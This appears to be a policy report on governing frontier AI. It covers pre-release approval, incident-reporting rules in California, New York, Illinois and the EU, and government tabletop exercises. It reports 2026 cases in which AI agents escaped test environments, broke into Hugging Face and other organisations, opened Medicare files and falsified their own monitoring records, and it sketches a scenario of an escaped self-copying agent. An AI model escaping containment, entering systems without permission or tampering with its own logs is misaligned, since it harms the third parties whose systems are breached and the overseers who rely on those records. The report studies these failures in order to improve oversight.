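Oversight is also expensive. Carpenter and Ezell count over 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its rules. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

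Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI could in future meet the conditions an approval system needs, and that better tests and experience with other rules would help. That supports trying lighter designs first, if there is time. Some conditions have improved since 2024. New York and Illinois will make large developers register. Testers can now measure hacking ability in some detail, so approval would suit cyber risks sooner than biological weapons.

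### Four designs and what they would have caught

Governments could rely on voluntary access to models, as Britain and the US federal framework do now. They could instead require disclosure of tests, as California does; independent audits, as Illinois will from 2028; or approval before release.

No US law gives the government a veto over the release of frontier models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the closest proposal, the American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill from November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it or after substantially changing it. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

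The table shows what each design would probably have done in the cases above.

| Design | Astra's simulated attacks | Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Found them, with no power to delay the release | Nothing, because the breaches happened in the developer's own tests | Nothing, because the voluntary test was itself the source |
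| Mandatory disclosure | Made the result public, as OpenAI's launch documents largely did | Brought them to light afterwards, if the duty covered failures during tests | Nothing, unless the duty also applied to testers |
| Independent audit | Little, unless OpenAI had promised to act on such results | Possibly prevented them, if the auditor inspected the test environment | Possibly prevented them, if someone audited AISI too |
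| Approval before release | Could have delayed the release or attached conditions | Nothing, if approval covered only the release | Nothing, and more tests could mean more incidents |

Only an approval requirement could have forced a different decision about Astra, and it is doubtful that it would have, even under the new bill. The NSA would look for abilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. AISI found that a model with such abilities used them without authorisation. A reviewer who measures only ability could miss that, and would probably have rated Sol and Astra only on their hacking skill.

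Approval has other drawbacks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a 60-day review could take up two-thirds of the time between versions. The government could also abuse its power to approve models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that even the voluntary order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, points out that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company is fighting in court. Supporters of binding rules can reply that voluntary access also leaves room for favouritism and gives courts less chance to review it.

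Audits would have helped most with the breaches, but a yearly visit can easily miss a network setting that someone changes the following week. Private testers also depend on developers for access. When Irregular published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, it thanked OpenAI for allowing such in-depth testing. The legal right to inspect would matter more than how often inspectors visit.

Rules for drug trials are a better guide to preventing breaches than approval at release. A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, because the trial itself can hurt them. Tests of AI agents that could reach outside systems can similarly harm people who aren't part of the test. A government could require permission before anyone runs a highly capable model with its filters off in a set-up that might connect to the internet. The regulator would approve the set-up, which is easier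 to define and inspect than a model that keeps changing, and a delay would hold up only that test rather than a product's release.

An inspection would not catch everything. OpenAI believed its agents were cut off from the internet, and an inspector could have overlooked the package store they escaped through. But permission could lapse after any sign of escape, which would have stopped the cyber tests in May.

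Requiring permission for dangerous tests would also be easy to try while the stakes are low. Britain could start with AISI and the developers that work with it, and compare the number of containment failures before and after. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed, which could provide a baseline.

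## Testing incident reporting

A permit for dangerous tests that lapses after an escape is useful only if the regulator hears about the escape. Incident reporting rules exist to make sure that it does. Each rule has to settle five things:

- which events count
- when the clock starts, and how long the developer then has
- who receives the report
- who investigates, and with what access
- what other developers, other governments and the public get to learn

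*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that in July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is, and adopts a definition that includes near misses. The study looked at nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It also covers other design choices, such as how to enforce a duty to report and whether the person reporting can stay anonymous.

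Reporting also differs from the informal briefings that developers already give. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes voluntary information sharing as an exchange in which both sides agree on what is useful to discuss. A company may well be more open in such a briefing, but it can leave out whatever it likes.

### Definitions and deadlines

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

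1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

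New York and Illinois use nearly the same four categories of incident. Only deception can count before anyone has been harmed, partly because California legislators changed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes, one of which limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The narrower definition is easier to apply, because a company usually knows whether somebody was hurt, while two engineers can disagree about whether a strange log entry was dangerous. However, it means officials hear about most failures only after the damage is done.

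Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines (2025). The code of practice sets reporting deadlines based on the kind of harm. It also covers harm that a model is only reasonably suspected of having caused, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
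|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | becomes aware of it |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; at most 15 days for other harms |
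| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline; urgency depends on the kind of harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. A company in California could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition. New York's wording is tighter because, according to Mondaq, the 72 hours begin once the company has learned enough facts, even if it hasn't yet decided whether the event qualifies. Illinois has a similar test, according to the National Law Review.

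The EU asks for the most follow-up. Developers that sign the code must update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. California and New York allow but don't require a developer to amend its first report. A first report written within 72 hours will often be wrong, so a short deadline without a duty to follow up may leave officials with the least reliable version.

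### How California handled the Hugging Face attack

California officials say no state rule required OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The office later added that the law was never intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

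The officials are clearly right about three of the four categories. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Deception is harder to rule out. Some of the agents falsified small parts of their own records, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The exemption for tests that provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation it was running to measure hacking skill. If it doesn't, the answer depends on whether the falsification demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that SB 53 doesn't define. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but another official could have reached the opposite one from the same facts.

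The reporting deadlines made no difference. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. If the attack had counted as a reportable incident, the company would have had until 23 July to report it under New York's rule and until 4 August under California's. Shortening the deadlines alone would therefore have changed nothing.

Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, because SB 53 lets any member of the public do so. But the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports, and "may" review everyone else's. That is a weakness in cases like this one, where the victim knew about the attack before the developer did.

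Senator Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed that bill, have since called for strengthening SB 53. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also did not cover the other cases that came to light over the summer, including a May case in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

### How the EU handled it

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European officials said on 31 July that both companies had reported their incidents to them before the news became public. The Commission could not yet compel the companies to say more, because its powers to demand information or recall a model began only on 2 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That date was 22 days after the agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face.

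Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, Borak reported on 26 August (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

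On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that newer models are technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

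Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission was again questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI incidents. She said it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

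The European channel worked better than California's because officials got early notice. But on 6 November, 109 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Individual reports do not provide a total unless someone requires one. A short quarterly list of every escape, including minor ones, would provide it routinely.

The companies could also contest the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that break out of a test, and some lawyers say its research exemption covers testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic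 e OpenAI*. Under that interpretation, the Act would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the weeks of warning signs inside OpenAI, before any agent had affected anyone in Europe.

In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They suggested it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which might get around the exemption. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

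### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The case makes a useful exercise because no regime in the table below clearly covered it. California's law was in force, but nobody was hurt. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and the EU's rules concern the European market. The table shows what each regime would have required if it had applied. OpenAI learned of the event sometime in August, so the table gives two reporting deadlines, one assuming it learned on August 1 and the other on August 31.

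| Rule | Does the event fit the definition? | Deadline if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August | Would notice on 10 September have been in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on 26 August or later |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason | 4 August | 3 September | No |
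| EU, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, depending on how serious the breach was | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| EU, longest deadline of 15 days | Possibly, if the breach harmed people's rights | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI learned on 26 August or later |

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out what its agent had done, and the government was told between 10 and 40 days after that. A shorter reporting deadline would have reduced only the second delay, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Even if OpenAI found out after 44 days, the first delay was the longer one.

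SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. Without both dates, the Office of Emergency Services can't use the form to check whether a company met the 15-day deadline or to tell which companies are slow to notice what their agents do. Adding one line to the form for the discovery date would fix this.

Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments or victims. Agents that can reach the internet can affect people in any country, so a reporting rule should also require developers to notify the owner of any system their agents enter.

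### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how to repair these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms that their agents had breached. Since several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, Kara concludes that the requirements have important gaps. He makes seven recommendations, and the events of 2026 supply evidence for each:

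1. **Include near misses.** California's officials received no mandatory report of the Hugging Face attack because it had not done enough harm. A rule that waits for injuries can miss a serious safety failure altogether.
2. **Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.** The attack began in an evaluation, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. California's form asks whether an incident involved internal use, so the state already covers such incidents in principle. But its exemption for some evaluations and the EU's exemption for research leave developers room to argue.
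3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research in voluntarily and limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that they looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the earlier warnings pass.
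4. **Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.** Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI made the connection.
5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** The EU code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, warns that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Agents can also tamper with their own records, as some did at OpenAI, so developers need copies that the agents can't change.
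6. **Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports.** A safe harbour here means some protection from penalties for a company that comes forward.
7. **Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons.** AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions days after OpenAI had announced its role in the attack but before it had published a technical account. Earlier warnings about what agents do with internet access might have prompted AISI to change its set-up.

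The proposal for safe harbours is the hardest to get right. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies in part on more than 80 cases of lost control that the company reported to the Attorney General. Other developers could conclude that counting such cases carefully exposes them to legal risk. An opinion piece in Independent Australia argues that organisations will hide near misses if disclosure brings only punishment. The EU code recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop a regulator from using the report's contents.

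People who want binding rules immediately can object that a safe harbour would let a careless company escape punishment by filing a report. A pilot could limit this by protecting only the report. The Attorney General could still sue over the incident using evidence obtained in other ways, and a company that reported late or left out something important would lose the protection. Kara's suggestion to run a pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much protection it takes to change what companies report.

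None of the seven recommendations deals with models that the developer no longer controls. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's computing threshold can't account for the risk from AI agents, which depends on how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they have. In June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The maker of an open-weight model usually can't see such incidents, so a reporting duty on developers alone would miss them. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that deploy models.

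They also warn that no standards exist for describing incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a standard reporting framework for the United States. It would help a great deal if New York and Illinois agreed on a reporting form with California before receiving their first reports.

### Where to draw the line for near misses

The phrase "could have caused harm" covers a huge number of events. An agent that tries a blocked web address could in theory have done damage by reaching it, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on one day in July. A state office that received a report of each attempt would soon stop reading them.

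A workable reporting rule could cover an agent that escapes its test environment, enters a system without permission, or falsifies the records used to monitor it. Officials can test this definition with little effort on events that have already happened. The table applies it to such events, treating the New York and Illinois laws as if they had been in force.

| Event in 2026 | Reportable under the state laws? | Reportable under the EU code? | Reportable under the near-miss rule? |
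|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet through the package store, May | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, July | No, according to California | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations during tests | No | Probably, if it affected the EU | Yes |
| AISI's test agents take 19 unsanctioned actions | No | Unclear, because AISI is not a provider | Only if the rule binds outside testers |
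| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | Probably not | Possibly, had it happened in the EU | Yes |
| Anthropic's biological weapons filters are missing from contractor chats | No | Probably not | No |

As the last row shows, the proposed rule covers only what agents do, so it would miss a safeguard that isn't working. Lawmakers could fix this by also counting it as an incident when any safeguard that a developer promises in its framework fails.

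The reporting deadline matters a great deal for near misses. On 4 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have had to report this by 7 July, the day it resumed its cyber tests and four days before the attack began. Under a 15-day rule, the report would have been due on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Developers could report minor events in a quarterly list, but they should report an escape within days because the next one may be worse.

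Early notice would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under SB 53 the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to stop a test. An official who understood the report could still have phoned OpenAI and asked what had changed since 4 July. That question might have made OpenAI's leaders look again at what the agents were doing.

### What aviation's system shows

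The usual model for near-miss reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The government set up the system in 1976 to catch that kind of warning. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report mistakes and close calls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, removes identifying details from the reports, and alerts the industry to hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.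 The system has collected more than two million reports.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System shows that people will admit to mistakes if the recipient can't punish them and they get something in return. NASA collects the reports while the FAA enforces the rules, which suggests a comparison among the states. Illinois will send incident reports directly to its attorney general, who can seek penalties, while California's go to an emergency office. If California's reports are more candid, that would support separating reporting from enforcement. But the same companies will report to both states, and a company that must tell Illinois's attorney general anyway gains little from being franker with California.

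As a model for AI it has serious limits:

- **Anonymity.** There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. Removing the company's name from a report about an escaped agent would hide very little.
- **Knowledge.** A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, or finds out soon afterwards. OpenAI took weeks to learn about the Medicare files.
- **Incentives.** Pilots are on board the aircraft, so they share the danger. A developer's near miss may endanger strangers, and reporting it may reveal commercial secrets to a rival.
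- **Stability.** Airliners stay in service for decades, so old reports remain useful. Developers replace their models every few months, and a pattern found in one model may not hold for the next.

In an aviation-style reporting system, the closest parallel to a pilot is an individual employee. Under such a system, one of the on-call staff who dealt with OpenAI's alert in June could have described it to a neutral body without accusing anyone of breaking the law. SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but an engineer who had only seen something strange would not have known whether it met that standard.

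Governments could try such a system at low cost. The body would need a few technical staff and a promise from prosecutors not to use its files, and it could begin with volunteers from two or three companies. A reasonable measure of success would be whether the body heard about any incident before the company's leaders understood what had happened.

### What California has published

California doesn't appear to have published any incident figures yet. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers and the public file reports, gives no counts. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't request them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary, but it will contain only anonymised and combined details. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise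 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the California Legislature.

If the first summary gives a total of zero, it will be almost impossible to tell whether nothing met the definition or a developer failed to report something that did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

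The office could make the summary more useful without new legislation by adding a few numbers that identify nobody:

- how many reports it received, and how many it judged to be below the threshold
- how many came from the public, and how many of those it reviewed
- how many incidents it learned of from the press before any developer told it
- the typical time from an event to its discovery, and from discovery to the report

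The office could also go through the incidents that became public in 2026 and state which ones it considers reportable and why. Developers would then know how it interprets "materially increased catastrophic risk" before New York and Illinois begin to apply the same words.

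## Rehearsing government response to an AI emergency

A prompt and candid incident report achieves little if the official who receives it doesn't know what to do next. If a developer told a government tonight that one of its agents had escaped and was copying itself onto other companies' computers, someone would have to decide within hours whether to order a shutdown, and someone else would have to say whether any law allowed it. Governments can practise these decisions in a tabletop exercise at almost no risk and without new legislation.

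### How to run an exercise

A tabletop exercise usually takes a few hours, or a few days at most, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024). A government that wants to find its own weaknesses, as well as teach its staff, has to do five things:

1. Choose the decision it wants to test. "Are we ready for AI?" is too vague to fail. "Who can order a developer to switch off a model that hospitals use?" has an answer, and the players either find it or don't.
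2. Invite the people who would make that decision, along with their lawyers. Each player should get a card listing the legal powers of the office. Otherwise players tend to give themselves powers that nobody has.
3. Write the injects, the timed pieces of news that move the story along. A good inject removes an option the players were relying on.
4. Keep a record. A notetaker writes down each decision, when the players made it, what they knew and which power they cited.
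5. Follow up. Every gap needs a named official and a deadline, and a later exercise should check the repair.

A rehearsal can take little time and effort. RAND's crisis games last two hours and require no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, 10 to 16 players act as the president's senior security officials, and an expert briefs them at the start of each of two turns. At the end, the players review their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

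### What the AI exercises found

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA did not disclose what the simulated incident was. The law firm Alston & Bird says the agency has since published a scenario in which attackers use AI to write phishing messages and trick an employee into downloading a malicious model.

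CISA held a second exercise later that year. Its aim, according to the agency's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, was to work out how companies and government should share information and cooperate after an AI security incident. CISA put the lessons into a playbook released in January 2025. But these exercises assumed that people were attacking through AI systems, and the playbook relies on companies sharing information voluntarily.

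RAND has since run a much larger series on a platform called Infinite Potential. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

The most relevant scenario is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents without a human controller are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

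*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter moves against Taiwan. If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, but they found a few steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and hardening critical infrastructure. The scenario revealed the culprit after a week. In the Hugging Face attack, it took nine days to learn who was responsible, and the answer came from OpenAI.

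Players in all four games also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut down just those. They wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that rivals could hold joint exercises, for example in unofficial talks, so that each side learns how the other handles emergencies.

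In three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a country whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis when they should have been responding to it, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against the company meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product.

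In the second turn, a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, which made the government's leverage over FlowGPT's maker useless. RAND ran these sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, so at least one government body now knows firsthand where such a response stalls.

Germany has since started to build some of the independent expertise that the players lacked. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and a small core team was working by August, according to LawAI (2026), where Winter and Bullock work. No public evidence connects the decision to the exercise.

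Other exercises have covered neighbouring problems:

- In seven games on "societal warfare", China exploited Americans' anger about AI before attacking AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games warns that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.
- Players in RAND's Viral Uplift game, about an AI-enabled biological crisis, wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*.
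- France prepared a cyber exercise for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The briefing for facilitators, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), has attackers poison an AI system's training data and later trigger a hidden backdoor. The victims include an invented national airport.
- Members and staff of two US House committees played through AI-backed attacks on ports, railways and airports during a Taiwan crisis, as SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports.
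- In Asia, ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026) covers a cyber crisis more generally.

### What a game can prove

One game is enough to show a gap in the government's response. If the right officials and their lawyers cannot say after two hours who may order a shutdown, running the game another 50 times would add little.

Games are much weaker evidence about what is likely to happen. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, has run its own game more than 30 times, with AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists among the players. Every run includes cyberattacks, and most end with superintelligence. But the game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen it, so someone who doubts that premise has no reason to be persuaded by the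 results.

The same caution applies to Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race between the United States, China and the leading companies. Its facilitators analysed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play over four years, and found that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. They relied on their own experience of running the games, and no outside observer scored the play. Their findings about how players reason are more reliable than any conclusions about how a real race would end.

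RAND's results have a similar weakness. Many Robot Insurgency players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent, largely because the scenario had already let it spread so far. According to RAND's table, only 17 of the 50 people in the four games were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, and in one game nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Their ideas may be good, but they are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. Players also don't have to justify their decisions to bereaved families or angry companies afterward.

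A major advantage of games over real laws is that an organiser can easily assign groups of players to different rules at random, which nobody can do with AI companies. Suppose a ministry recruited eight groups and gave four of them, chosen at random, a legal power to order a shutdown. If the power made no difference, the chance that all four groups with it would decide faster than all four without it would be 1 in 70, or 1.4 per cent. That would be a clearer result than lawmakers could get from the records of eight developers. However, it would show only whether the power speeds up decisions, not whether those decisions are good.

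RAND plans something similar. Smith and colleagues say future players may get a capability that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid attribution of an attack, to see how much it helps.

AI models can also play these games. HAIWIRE is an open-source game in which players draw a random AI incident and then a series of random complications. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a simulated game takes less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. Simulated games could help organisers find gaps in a scenario before ministers take part. They can't replace exercises with officials, who have to play to learn anything.

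### What happened after the pandemic exercises

Pandemic planning is the best available test of whether exercises change anything, because two governments rehearsed not long before COVID-19.

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local emergency bodies spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, rehearsing their response to a fictional influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population. The official report found that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and that social care was one of the weak points. The government didn't publish the report until 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it. According to evidence heard by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations by June 2020. They had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for a no-deal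 Brexit.

The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The draft report is dated October 2019, three months before the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. The same problems appeared during the pandemic.

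The British case is more damning because Britain had 39 months to act on what it had learned, while the Americans had only about three after their draft report. Nobody could have rebuilt the supply of masks in three months, so Crimson Contagion mainly shows that a rehearsal can come too late.

Cygnus led to one change, which was that officials drafted emergency legislation that became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Ministers introduced that bill on 19 March 2020 and it became law on 25 March. A draft law costs little and can be kept for years, whereas spare hospital capacity needs money every year. If that is why the legislation was prepared and the capacity was not, governments should expect AI exercises to produce legal texts and contact lists more readily than technical staff or backup systems, and they should budget for the staff and systems separately.

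Both exercises also rehearsed for an influenza pandemic, and the Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An AI programme that rehearses only one kind of failure could likewise leave the government unprepared for a different one.

### A worked scenario: 72 hours

The scenario below tests who can order an AI agent stopped when it is spreading between countries, and under what law. The US government hosts the exercise. The players are officials from the FBI, the Justice Department, CISA, the Commerce Department, the State Department and California's emergency office, with liaison officers from Germany and Britain. Someone who has worked at an AI company plays the developer, and a lawyer who is not a player checks every claim of legal authority. The scenario covers 72 hours and takes about four hours to play. The details are invented.

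| Hour | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A hosting company in Virginia and a hospital group in Germany find the same unknown program on their servers. It steals passwords, copies itself and demands nothing. Its traffic leads to a US developer's model. | How to find out what the developer knows |
| 20 | The developer admits that the agent escaped from an internal test. It reaches the model through stolen customer accounts, and takes over new ones as fast as the developer closes them. Suspending the model for everyone would cut it off, but hospitals and banks use the model too. The developer wants another day. | Whether to order a shutdown |
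| 40 | The agent has downloaded an open-weight model and no longer needs the developer's. It is on 3,000 servers in 11 countries. The FBI has a tool that deletes it but crashes about one server in 100. | Whether to enter other people's computers |
| 60 | A hospital system in Ohio fails and two patients die. Some of the remaining copies are on servers in China, and a senator blames Beijing on television. | Whether to declare a national emergency, and who talks to China |

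At **hour 6**, the players consider whether the government can force the developer to share information. The agent hasn't injured anyone, so California's law requires no report. The Stored Communications Act lets a company voluntarily give the government its customers' messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but there is no sign of one yet. The developer may hand over its own test logs, but to force it to, prosecutors would need a subpoena or a warrant, and therefore a suspected crime. The players will probably find that they depend on the developer's goodwill for most of the first day, as the European officials did.

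At hour 20, the players ask whether anyone can order the shutdown. No US official has an obvious power to do it. California's office can review reports but can't stop a model, and CISA's emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is one of the president's broadest tools, but it covers only threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and this agent came from an American company. That leaves asking a judge for an emergency order or pressuring the developer. The German liaison officer may point out that the European Commission can now have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU. The players should find out whether it could do so overnight.

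At hour 40 of the scenario, the FBI might have legal authority to delete the agent from computers inside the United States. Since 2016, a federal court rule has let a single judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in many districts at once. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' code from hundreds of servers running Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. But the rule applies to investigations of computer crime, and the relevant offences require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. If the agent escaped by accident, there may be no such crime. The FBI could say it hasn't ruled out a human culprit, but that argument would get weaker as evidence of an accident came in.

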